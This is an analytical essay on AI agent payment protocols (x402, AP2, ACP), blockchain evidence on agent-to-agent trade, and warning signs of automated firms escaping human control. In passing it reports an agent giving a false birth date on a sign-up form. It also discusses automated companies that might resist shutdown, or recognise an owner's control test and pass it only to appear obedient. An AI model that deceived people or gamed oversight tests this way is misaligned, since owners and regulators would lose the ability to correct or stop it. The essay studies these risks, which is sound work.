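*x402 Specification v2* gives the example of a program that requests market data from a server. The server responds with code 402, a price, the currency it accepts and the address of the seller's wallet. The price is one cent, expressed as 10,000 millionths of a USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency, here the dollar). The buyer's wallet then signs an authorisation that names the buyer's and seller's addresses and the amount. The authorisation is valid for 65 seconds and contains a random number that works only once, so nobody can use it to charge the buyer twice.

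The server can pass the authorisation to a "facilitator", a service that checks the signature, the amount, the time limit and the wallet's balance, and then submits the payment to a blockchain. The facilitator can't change the amount or the recipient, because the signature covers both. Sellers who don't want to depend on an outside facilitator can run their own. Once the payment goes through, the server delivers the data.

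Cards are impractical for very small sales, since US online shops typically pay around 30 cents plus 3 percent per card payment. With the x402 payment protocol, the buyer and seller need no accounts, subscriptions or API keys (the passwords that programs use), according to Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*.

This exchange doesn't require a person. The signature proves that whoever or whatever controls the wallet's key agreed to pay, and the specification explicitly leaves budgets to the agent's developers.

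x402 now has most of the payments industry behind it. The x402 Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, began formal operations in July 2026 with the support of American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe, according to Dautner (2026), in *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*. PayPal took a seat on its governing board in November, as EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026) reports. OSS Korea's *x402* (2026), a set of conference slides, puts traffic at about 75 million payments in 30 days, though such counts don't show who is paying whom.

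### What a spending limit can and can't do

Anyone who wants to limit an agent that pays by x402 has to do it in the wallet. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, by Papper, describes a design in which a person holds an Account Wallet and creates Virtual Wallets for her agents. She can give each agent an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment, and an agent that runs out can ask her for more. Papper reasons that people worry less about an agent responsible for $10 than about one responsible for $1,000, and that $10 is plenty for trying services that cost a few cents.

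InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that in August 2026 users could reserve a name but couldn't yet pay with Cloudflare's wallet. It adds that each limit applies to one payment at a time, and that Cloudflare hasn't published what happens when an agent makes several payments at once. If an agent with $20 left sends five $6 payments at the same moment, and the wallet checks each one against the $20 before deducting any, all five pass and the agent spends $30.

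The limits also can't express rules that relate one payment to another, such as never paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour. And they add up across agents, so someone who gives 200 agents a $10 limit each has $2,000 at stake.

### Signed permission to buy sneakers

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) starts with a person signing a mandate, a record of what they have authorised an agent to buy. The payment company Worldline gives the example of a shopper who wants a limited-edition pair of sneakers from a particular shop on release day for less than €250.

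Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent asked to buy shoes on their release day first drafts two open mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. The shopper reads the conditions on a screen that no language model may control, then signs the mandates. The mandates contain the agent's public key, which lets others check the agent's signature and prevents a different agent from using the mandates. On release day, the shop sends the agent a signed checkout with the shoes and the price. The agent fills in closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key.

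The company that holds the shopper's payment details then checks that the purchase meets her conditions before releasing a payment credential, and the shop checks that the agent is allowed to buy these items. If the purchase came to €260, the payment company would have to refuse. A shopper who prefers to decide for herself can sign the finished checkout instead.

AP2's main strength is that it treats the agent as a potential attacker and so requires ordinary code to do all the checking. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, dishonest businesses could make some agents send them every payment. A mandate's spending limit would stop a shop from getting €2,000, though the shop could still talk an agent into buying a bad pair of sneakers for €249.

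AP2 has some gaps. It forbids an agent to use the same open mandate for several purchases but makes the agent responsible for complying, although a payment company could presumably also refuse a mandate it had seen before. AP2 also accepts an approved agent provider's signature in place of the shopper's, so a shop might have only the provider's assurance that the shopper agreed to the purchase.

### Checkout in ChatGPT, and the card networks

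The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) covers more of the shopping process. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built it, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a desk lamp and chooses a $40 one. ChatGPT opens a checkout with the shop and fills in the cart and delivery details. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI then prepares a one-time payment request, with a maximum amount and an expiry time based on what the buyer chose. The shop's payment processor turns the request into a token, which OpenAI passes to the shop, and the shop charges the $40 as it would for any other order. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* states that the shop, not OpenAI, is legally the seller.

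OpenAI used ACP for Instant Checkout, which let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT. It closed the service in March 2026 after about five months. Lumar's *ACP*, last checked in mid-November, classifies the protocol as an early pilot in decline. It also cites an estimate that only about 30 merchants went live.

Walmart offered around 200,000 products through OpenAI's checkout in ChatGPT. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase there as on Walmart's own website. A senior Walmart official called the experience unsatisfying. An unsatisfying shopping experience would hardly matter to a purchasing agent, so the checkout's failure with human shoppers is weak evidence about trade between machines.

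OpenAI tried again on November 13 with ChatGPT Wallet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains that the buyer reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a token with a separate card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that buyers keep their card's usual protections in eligible disputes. So far, only US subscribers to the Pro plan can use the wallet.

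OpenAI expects people to eventually let their agents handle purchases entirely, setting limits on spending, categories or dates instead of approving each purchase. This would save time, which is also why the boards in Critch's scenario stopped their check-ins, though far less is at stake in buying something like a desk lamp than in running a company.

The card networks want to know which agent is paying and what its user allowed. Their technical body, EMVCo, has released a draft framework for agent payments by card. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see information about what the consumer authorised. Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International are also developing common standards for identifying agents, called Know-Your-Agent. Each company would keep its own risk controls,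 according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026).

According to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse agent in its first weeks, with purchases averaging over $200.

### How agents find each other

An agent also has to find suppliers and tell them what it wants. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an AI system see which tools a server offers and use them, for instance to search a database. With Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a description of what it can do, and other agents send it tasks and get back results.

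Neither A2A nor MCP moves money. A builder's agent could use A2A to find a supplier of window frames, ask for 40 of them and receive a quote, but it would need another system to pay. *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* describes how this payment protocol puts mandates inside ordinary A2A messages, and x402 payments can accompany both A2A messages and MCP requests.

MCP also makes agents easier to supervise. As the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* explains, the July 2026 version puts the name of the requested tool in a header, so a company's network equipment can count or redirect requests without reading the body of each one.

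### The systems compared

| System | Who holds the money | What a person must approve | Identity on record | Can the buyer get the money back? | Who can block a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Whoever controls the wallet's key | Nothing, unless the wallet has limits | Wallet addresses | Only if the seller refunds it | Seller, facilitator, stablecoin issuer, wallet provider (if any) |
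| AP2 | Buyer's bank or payment provider | Each purchase, or conditions in advance | Signatures of the buyer (or agent provider), the agent and the shop | Depends on the payment method | Shop, payment provider, network, processor |
| ACP | Buyer's bank | Each purchase | Buyer and shop | Usually, under card rules | Agent provider, shop, processor, bank |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Buyer's bank | Each purchase | Buyer, and what she approved | In eligible disputes | OpenAI, shop, card network, bank |

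Firms can combine these systems, for example by using an AP2 mandate to prove that a person agreed and x402 to move the money. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are working on shared standards so their agents can communicate.

### Three agents and one signature

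Suppose an analyst at a battery company asks her research agent to estimate next year's lithium supply. She signs an AP2 mandate that lets the agent spend up to $20 with any of three data sellers before midnight. One seller's agent offers, for $8, an estimate based on satellite photographs of lithium ponds. The research agent buys it, and the seller can check that the analyst's mandate covers the purchase.

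The data agent needs $3 of computing from a third company's agent to process the photographs. It can't use the analyst's mandate, because the mandate contains her research agent's key and AP2 doesn't currently cover passing mandates between agents. It therefore uses x402 to pay from its own company's wallet. The computing company's agent sees which address paid the $3 but gets no information about the analyst.

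Her authority therefore ends with the first purchase. This is normal, since when someone buys a loaf of bread, it is the baker who authorises the order of flour. Whether anyone authorises the $3 of computing depends on how the data company set up its wallet.

An agent that buys computing may spend an allowance or the money it earns from sales. If an employee gave it an allowance of $50 a week, a person decided how much it could spend, though perhaps not on what, and she can cancel the allowance. If the agent pays its costs out of its sales, nobody needs to top up its wallet. For example, an agent that takes in $8 per order and spends $3 has $500 after 100 orders, and its purchases continue even if the employee leaves and the company doesn't replace her. The company selling the computing can't tell from the payment how the wallet is funded.

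If the estimate turns out to be made up and the analyst paid by card, her bank may take the $8 back from the data company, which still can't recover the $3 it spent on computing. Automated sellers therefore have good reason to prefer payments that nobody can reverse, and automated buyers to prefer payments they can dispute.

The three firms could also trade in a circle, with the computing company buying electricity price forecasts from the battery company's research agent. Most of these purchases would need no new human signature, but the firms would still need money to make them. If each firm spent 80 percent of its income inside the circle and the rest on electricity and chips from outside, the analyst's $8 would lead to $40 of sales in total and then run out. A payment protocol can speed up the payments, but it can't bring the firms closer to demand closure.

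### How much of an obstacle was payment?

Papper writes that an agent trying a new service runs into a login page designed for people, has to ask a human to add a payment method, and often gives up. A service that takes x402 doesn't need a sign-up form, so agents can't lie on one. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, gave a false date of birth on a sign-up form.

The change could matter even more for companies without owners. US banks generally have to identify the people who own or control a company before opening an account for it. Shawn Bayern's memberless LLC might have trouble naming anyone, but its software could create a wallet in seconds without anyone's permission.

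Payment was never much of an obstacle to most trade between firms. A steel company's software can already send an electronic invoice and receive a bank transfer, and large firms have bought from each other in roughly this way for decades. Agent payment protocols mainly speed up small purchases between strangers of data, software and computing, which were already among the easiest things for agents to trade. The protocols make almost no difference to the mines, power stations and chip plants that physical closure depends on.

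### Better records, and people who could refuse

Auditors in Critch's story have no useful records, but x402 would leave fairly good ones. The blockchain publishes the amount, time and both addresses for every payment, and the seller's server receives a description of what the buyer wanted. An auditor with the seller's records who knew who owned each address could reconstruct the data agent's business in more detail than from bank statements. AP2's mandates and receipts record both the purchase and the permission for it, but the specification doesn't settle how long anyone has to keep them.

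The story's board members couldn't have learned whom their companies were really serving even from a complete list of payments, because a million valid mandates for lithium data, computing and electricity look the same whether or not any of the batteries reach a household.

The ability to refuse payments is probably a bigger problem for the story than the records are. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at any address, so a company that leaves its bank for USDC still depends on an issuer that could stop its payments. The company could switch to a token that nobody can freeze, if its suppliers would take it. Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets. Cloudflare's network reaches roughly one in five websites, so its rules for agents would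 affect a large part of the web.

These powers make a production web easier to stop while it is small. But the companies that hold them will mostly use them to protect their own business. A payment company has little reason to turn away a customer that pays its fees and breaks no law. A shop can block agents without losing much business when they place 1 percent of its orders, but not when they place 60 percent. Governments could require companies to use these powers, which would probably be much easier early on.

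### Which design choices matter

Card networks focus most on identity, but requiring a named owner in one payment protocol would achieve little, because companies without owners would use another that doesn't require one. Critch describes a similar scenario in which countries attract automated companies with looser rules. Cloudflare's wallets let agents choose whether to identify themselves, and each business decides whether to deal with those that don't. In x402, facilitators can't enforce identification because sellers can run their own facilitators. A law that applied to sellers and stablecoin issuers would be harder to get around.

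Linking the purchases in a chain would help more. If AP2 let the data agent pass on part of the analyst's mandate, the computing company could see a person's signature behind the order and refuse orders without one. The data company might object to its customers learning who its suppliers are, though AP2 already lets an agent reveal only the conditions each check requires.

The most important choice in setting up an agent's wallet is probably who can take the money back. In Papper's design, the owner of the Account Wallet controls the funds and the agent only spends them. The owner can therefore withdraw the money on a vague suspicion, even if she doesn't understand the records. If the agent holds the only key to its wallet, she can't recover the money however well she understands them. x402 works with both arrangements.

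Expiry dates matter when owners stop paying attention. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, whereas a weekly allowance can renew itself until somebody cancels it. If everyone at the data company left and a person had to renew the agent's permission every 30 days, the agent would stop buying computing within a month. With an allowance, it would continue until the company's account was empty. If it had its own key and made a $5 profit on every order, it would continue for as long as people like the analyst kept buying its estimates, and perhaps longer if other agents bought them too.

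## Warning signs in payment records, company accounts and national statistics

If AI agents had begun to keep each other in business, companies like the data seller would have fewer customers like the analyst, and more of their sales would go to other agents. This change would be easiest to see in x402 payments, because they settle on public blockchains that anyone can read.

### What 138 million payments bought

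Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, published the best-known count of x402 payments in October 2026. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that software had made about 138.5 million of these payments by the end of September on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the total was only about 1,500 in mid-2025, and that more than 87 percent of the payments were for less than ten cents.

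Most of the categories of AI agent purchases in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) would be familiar to programmers. The largest is answers from AI models, at perhaps two cents for a question and eight cents for a piece of code. The second is data and searches, such as market prices, news summaries and academic papers. US wallets made 88.1 percent of the payments for AI models and Chinese wallets 0.1 percent, probably because Chinese developers can use good open models for free. Chinese wallets made about 90 percent of the payments for automated code checks, mainly to one service.

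Chainalysis studied x402 because Coinbase designed it for agents, but the Chainalysis total seems to include every x402 payment on Base, whatever software made it. Blockchain data alone can't show which of these payments agents made. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment leaves the same trace as any other USDC transfer that the payer signs and somebody else submits, so a count of those traces is an upper bound on the number of x402 payments.

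TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, tried to find the agents. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) starts with 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average. Removing wallets that pay themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers leaves $25.6 million, about half the original total.

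Hodge then applies two tests to the remaining wallets. A wallet passes the looser test if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. To pass the stricter one, it must also show this pattern for months and either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller. Depending on the test, the wallets that pass account for between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the remaining money, or $154,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months.

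Suppose one program pays a weather service two cents every hour, and another pays several services between one and nine cents each while compiling a report. The first fails both tests even if a language model runs it, while the second can pass both even if it is a simple script. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that keep paying one service the same price.

The dollar limit may be a bigger problem. According to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, Chainalysis found that payments above $1 carry 95 percent of the value, so a test that excludes wallets averaging more than a dollar was likely to exclude most of the value. An agent that rents a graphics processor for $4 an hour would fail the test. The agents' share could therefore be higher than 7.5 percent, although nobody has shown that agents make the larger payments.

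Chainalysis and TRM disagree less than their headlines suggest, because Chainalysis counts payments on one blockchain and TRM tracks the amount spent on three. Agents could easily make a large share of the payments but account for a tiny share of the spending. Both companies also found a lot of speculation in the early figures. People could create a novelty token called PING only by paying through x402, which attracted many wallets that had nothing to do with agents. In TRM's breakdown of purchases, speculation and one AI analysis service dominated late 2025, a single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026, and AI services returned in the middle of the year.

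### How easily the totals change

Other analysts get different totals. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives $15.0 million after adjustments, while OpenZeppelin (2026) cites an estimate of $73 million by April 2026. Copper's *Opening bell* attributes 44 percent of a $52 million total to Base wallets that paid themselves in a single month. Faking payments is cheap because the facilitator usually pays the network fee. Someone with two wallets and one dollar can create $1,000 of apparent trade by sending the dollar back and forth a thousand times.

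Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gets a far higher figure for August 2026 alone because it includes every payment signed the same way. A single service that moves USDC between blockchains handled 88 percent of the money. Most payments that Bitquery attributes to agents come from two sources. On Base, one wallet paid one address about three times a second for 52 days. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others.

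Bitquery puts the agents' spending on the two blockchains at about $57,000 for the month. This looks like a mistake, because the one-cent payments on Polygon alone come to $57,000. The busy wallet on Base paid about seven tenths of a cent each time, so it would have spent roughly as much again, though even the combined total would be very small.

Dune's *Agentic payments* describes a dataset that classifies every agentic payment as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. A wallet paying itself is not commerce, so an economist who used the label without checking could mistakenly report a boom in trade between machines. It would also be a mistake to assume that payments between a company's own agents are suspicious, since the company might have a good reason for them. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that researchers who classified 136.7 million payments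 on Base warned that their categories don't establish intent.

### Do the sellers also buy?

Demand closure depends on where the buyers' money comes from. According to Grigera Naón, developers fund the agents' wallets, and about 90 percent of active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71 percent a year earlier. This suggests that developers now use the agents for regular work, and that most agents spend allowances rather than their own earnings.

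Payment records don't clearly show money circulating among automated firms. One address on Base had received 13.2 million payments but sent only six, though this is just one seller, and its owner may spend the money elsewhere. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a little-known tracker, puts all trade between agents so far at about $1.0 million. It could link only 584 of the 39,843 paying addresses to a named agent.

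An analyst could calculate what share of each wallet's spending is funded by its sales to other agents. A rise in this share across thousands of unrelated wallets would be the best early evidence of demand closure that these records could provide. The analyst would first have to group the wallets by owner, which is difficult but possible. Bitquery, for example, found that 20 wallets submitted nine of every ten payments on Base, and that a single wallet had funded all 20.

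For comparison, US consumers spent $2.3 trillion online in 2024, according to *Agentic Commerce* (Batra, Panjwani and colleagues, 2025), or $52.7 million about every 12 minutes. US private industries spend $21 trillion a year on inputs, or $52.7 million about every 80 seconds. If x402 payments grew a thousandfold, they would still equal only about 0.2 percent of that input spending.

Public blockchain records would also omit most of the trade that matters for physical closure, since a robot maker would probably pay for steel by bank transfer. Even ordinary shops struggle to see what agents buy. In PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Agent Advantage*, 90 percent of merchants reported signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own websites or apps could consistently follow an AI-driven visit to a purchase.

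### When suppliers finance their customers

Money already circulates among AI companies in far larger amounts than through x402. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, which would use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.

Suppose Microsoft and Nvidia invest the full $15 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic spends it on Microsoft's computing, and Microsoft spends half of that on Nvidia's chips. (The half is an invented figure.) Microsoft then has $15 billion of sales and Nvidia $7.5 billion, and both also own shares in Anthropic. Together they report $22.5 billion of revenue, although nobody outside the three companies has bought anything. US GDP would normally include only the chips, minus any part the US imports.

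This looks a lot like demand closure, but the investments cover only half of Anthropic's commitment. The other $15 billion has to come from customers or other investors. If customers pay, the deal is fairly ordinary supplier finance, much like a car maker lending people money to buy its cars. If other investors pay, the deal lasts only as long as they expect customers to come. Some of the money also goes to outside companies at every step, because Microsoft has to pay for electricity and Nvidia has to pay the factories that make its chips.

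Investors became less confident in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters mentioned worries about financing and the returns on AI spending in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

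Later that month, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

AI companies raise a great deal of money from outside investors, and when those investors become less sure who will eventually pay, the next data centre costs more to finance. This dependence is fairly good evidence that the industry doesn't have demand closure.

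One test of whether the loop would survive without investors would be whether companies kept ordering chips for a year or two after new financing stopped. The fall in share prices doesn't show this, because lower share prices don't in themselves cancel chip orders or end Anthropic's contract.

Even then, Microsoft could keep buying chips for years with the money it earns from office software. An observer who looked only at the AI companies might conclude that their loop needed no human customers, when office workers' employers were paying for it. To avoid this mistake, the observer would need to know how much of each company's revenue came from customers it had financed and where the rest came from, but company accounts rarely show either.

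### The signs and who measures them

No official statistic measures any of the three conditions directly. The nearest substitutes are below, with US figures unless the table gives another place.

| Sign | What it would show | Who measures it now | Latest value | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with automated firms on both sides | Demand closure may be forming | Nobody fully; TRM and others cover x402 | $154,000 to $1.9 million from likely agents since May 2025, with sellers of unknown kind | One owner's wallets paying each other; simple scripts; high-frequency trading |
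| Chains of sales that reach no human buyer | Demand closure | Nobody | None | Data centres that companies build ahead of demand |
| Firms without human staff or signatories | Automated firms are spreading, perhaps beyond their owners' control | Company registers and the Census Bureau, in part | Nearly 30 million businesses without employees in 2022, almost all with a person in charge | Self-employment; shell companies |
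| Falling consumption and labour shares | People are losing influence as customers and workers | Bureau of Economic Analysis; Bureau of Labor Statistics | Consumption about 70 percent of GDP; labour about 60 percent of income | An investment boom; high profits that still go to people |
| Settlement outside audited currencies | Auditors see less, and fewer people can block a payment | Blockchain analysts | 0.4 percent of x402 value outside USDC | Speculation; ordinary crime |
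| Land and power moving away from human use | Absolute disempowerment may be approaching | Energy agencies; land registers | Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 | Data centres that serve people; crops for fuel |
| Failed attempts to stop a firm | Loss of owner control | Courts and regulators, case by case | No known case involving an automated firm | A firm that wins in court; a firm abroad |

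High-frequency trading resembles a self-sustaining economy of automated firms but isn't one, because the programs trade financial assets, not inputs to production, and people own the trading firms. *Agentic Commerce* (Activant Capital, 2026) calls it one of the oldest examples of agents trading with agents. The programs have traded with each other in enormous volumes for decades, without a person approving each trade. But a program can't use the shares it buys to make more shares, so the trade doesn't reproduce anything. A count of trade between machines is therefore of little use as a warning sign unless it separates inputs from financial assets.

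Chains of sales are probably the most useful thing that nobody measures. US statisticians publish tables of what each industry buys from every other, but they don't separate automated firms from the rest. If an automated haulier bought trucks from an automated truck maker, both firms would be averaged in with thousands of human-run companies.

Belgium comes closest to having the right data. Belgian firms tell the tax authority how much they sell each year to each domestic business customer, above a small threshold. The central bank can combine these reports with company accounts, which include staff numbers. It could then look for groups of firms with few or no staff that sell mostly to each other. Many of these groups would be innocent, such as a family's property companies renting buildings to one another, but investigators could check them by hand.

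### Surveys that would miss an automated firm

Statistics on AI use are up to date and published often. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit from AI, the same share as before.

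These surveys measure how people use AI at work, which is a poor guide to how many firms could operate without people. A law firm where every lawyer uses AI daily still has lawyers who can refuse a client. Gallup interviews employees, and the Census Bureau surveys businesses that have employees, so neither covers a company with no staff. If automated firms replaced half of an industry, the results for the remaining human-run firms might not change.

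Company registers could fill the gap by recording how many people work for each company and who can sign for it. Britain already requires company directors to verify their identity, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made them report who owns or controls them. One person could still sign for 10,000 companies, but the register would show the same name on all of them.

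### Which signs come early enough

The consumption share of GDP is easy to find and goes back decades, but it would react slowly. Suppose the equipment that automated firms make for each other starts at 1 percent of GDP and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy, including consumption, grows by 2 percent a year.

| Year | Automated firms' equipment, share of GDP | Consumption, share of GDP |
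|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 70% |
| 2 | 4% | 68% |
| 4 | 13% | 62% |
| 6 | 36% | 45% |

After two years, the consumption share has fallen by only two percentage points, which an ordinary investment boom could also cause. Four years later, automated firms account for more than a third of the economy. People's consumption has grown the whole time, so few would have felt anything was wrong. Direct measurements of the automated firms' trade would have shown it quadrupling in the first two years.

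Labour's share of income might give even less warning, because it could collapse suddenly. It is still worth watching, since a long decline would give people a reason to secure other income while they can still strike.

Early signs could be a rising share of agents' spending funded by sales to other agents, groups of staffless firms that mostly supply each other, and a move to currencies that nobody can freeze. According to Hodge, 99.6 percent of x402 value settles in USDC. While that continues, USDC's issuer, Circle, can block a payment if a court orders it to. If large automated firms began to accept only a token without an issuer, governments would probably have months or years to respond while the firms still needed banks to pay for land, electricity and human labour.

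Power use could also give an early warning, because a data centre's developer usually applies for a grid connection years before the site runs at full capacity. The application shows how much electricity the site will need but not who will buy the computing, which a regulator could ask. If the site will serve hospitals and households, its electricity is still going to human use. A warning from competition for land may come too late, because by the time data centres outbid farmers, many people could already be struggling to afford food.

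All the early signs would produce a lot of false alarms, which is a good reason to ask questions before doing anything more drastic. Asking 1,000 firms to name their main customers and the person who can shut the firm down takes little effort, even if 999 have good answers. Closing them all would do a lot of damage. A government that waited for a sign with no innocent explanation would probably have to wait until a shutdown failed, which would mostly confirm that the owners or the government had already lost control.

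A legal order can cut demand for a software service without stopping it. In 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Many people stopped using it, but its central programs kept running because nobody could change or delete them. They were ordinary software that owned no factories and made no business decisions, so they were very different from a production web.

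Owners can test whether they are still in control before an emergency arises. A board could order its automated company to stop production for a day each year, or to pay an unusually large dividend, and then check that it did. The machines in Christiano's story might well pass, so a pass is much weaker evidence of control than a failure is of its loss. A company's software might also recognise the test, just as Claude Fable 5.2 suspected one when a customer complained. The dividend is probably the better test, because a company that pays it only to look obedient still gives up the money.

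## Google DeepMind's proposal for separated agent markets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Google DeepMind team, favors designing the market before automated firms start trading with each other. Warning signs and shutdown tests only help after that trading has begun. The paper uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade, and it proposes barriers, money and rules that would let people steer this economy.

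Google DeepMind's proposal classifies agent economies by whether somebody designed the market or it grew by accident as people adopted agents. It also classifies them by permeability, meaning how much the agents' market and the human economy can affect each other.

| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| By design | A simulated town where 100 agents trade play money | The office market where agents traded Anthropic employees' real belongings |
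| By accident | A company's agents start swapping computing credits that nobody outside accepts | Agents buy data from strangers with dollar stablecoins |

The computing credits are an invented example, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that a barrier could arise by accident if people and agents found it hard to trade with each other. Permeability also depends on the size of the agents' market. People might hardly notice its collapse if it made up 0.1 percent of the economy, but no barrier would contain the damage if it made up 30 percent.

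### Why they expect an accidental, open market

Companies adopt agents one at a time for their own reasons, and an agent is more useful if it can deal with anybody and pay in ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect that, unless somebody intervenes, a vast market will emerge that nobody designed, wide open to the human economy. Agents would simply be taking part in the existing economy, as they already do when they spend stablecoins.

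Separation is a collective action problem that no single company can solve. Suppose each of 100 companies gains $1 million a year by letting its agents trade freely, but each one that does so adds $50,000 a year to the expected crash losses of every company. Opening up is worth $950,000 a year to a company whatever the others do. If they all open up, each gains $1 million and expects to lose $5 million. A company that keeps its agents behind a barrier while the other 99 open up gives up the $1 million and still expects to lose $4.95 million. Solving the problem would probably take a government or an agreement among the companies that run the payment networks.

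### The 2010 flash crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed, then mostly recovered the same afternoon. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and think automated trading probably made the crash worse. US regulators found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 futures contracts, many of them with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fall spread from futures to individual shares, a few of which briefly traded for a cent.

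Tomašev and colleagues expect agents' bargaining to speed up in the same way, and fear that a crash among agents could spill over into the real economy. Suppose agents arrange most of a country's lorry deliveries, and a faulty signal makes them all cancel and rebook at once. If the agents control the lorries directly, shops could run out of food before anyone finds the fault. Requiring people to release each batch of orders to the drivers could keep the disruption inside the agents' market.

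The flash crash is better evidence for pauses than for separation. An automatic five-second halt was enough to stop the fall in the futures market, even though that market remained connected to the others. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 follow-up by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, proposes similar circuit breakers for agents, ranging from higher fees for a few unusually fast agents to a pause in all non-essential trade.

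### A separate currency

One way to build a barrier is to give agents their own currency. They would pay each other in credits, which people and companies could buy or cash in at a supervised exchange.

Suppose agents hold 500 million credits, and the exchange buys up to 5 million credits a day at a dollar each. If a bug makes every agent sell at once, only $5 million leaves on the first day, and people have time to find the bug. If the agents held dollars instead, they could move all $500 million within minutes.

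Tomašev and colleagues also suggest using several currencies, perhaps one for a particular town and another for shared computing, so that a problem in one doesn't have to spread to the others. They accept that agents will have to deal with human businesses, and write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless".

Losses can also spread through loans despite an exchange limit. If a bank lends a company $10 million with the company's credits as security and the credits become worthless, the bank may lose its money even though nobody has exchanged any credits. Regulators would have to watch both the exchange and what banks accept as security.

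### Auctions that start from equal budgets

People with better agents may keep getting better deals, as some did in Anthropic's office market. Tomašev and colleagues adapt a remedy from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined giving everyone the same amount of money and then auctioning a society's resources. The result passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer what someone else ended up with, including unspent money. In Tomašev and colleagues' version, each person gets the same number of credits, which their agents use to bid for things like computing time and data.

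Suppose Ana and Ben get 100 credits each. Their agents bid for an hour of fast computing and for access to a medical database. The highest bidder wins each item and pays the second-highest bid.

| | Computing | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to Ana | 60 | 20 |
| Worth to Ben | 40 | 50 |
| Result if agents bid these values | Ana pays 40 | Ben pays 20 |

Ana ends up with the computing and 60 credits, which together are worth 120 to her. She values Ben's database and 80 credits at only 100. Ben values his own result at 130 and Ana's at 100, so neither envies the other.

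Now suppose Ana's agent misjudges her needs and bids only 30 for the computing. Ben's agent wins both items for 50 credits. Ana has her 100 credits but would value Ben's result at 130, so the auction fails the envy test despite the equal budgets. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid better, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part.

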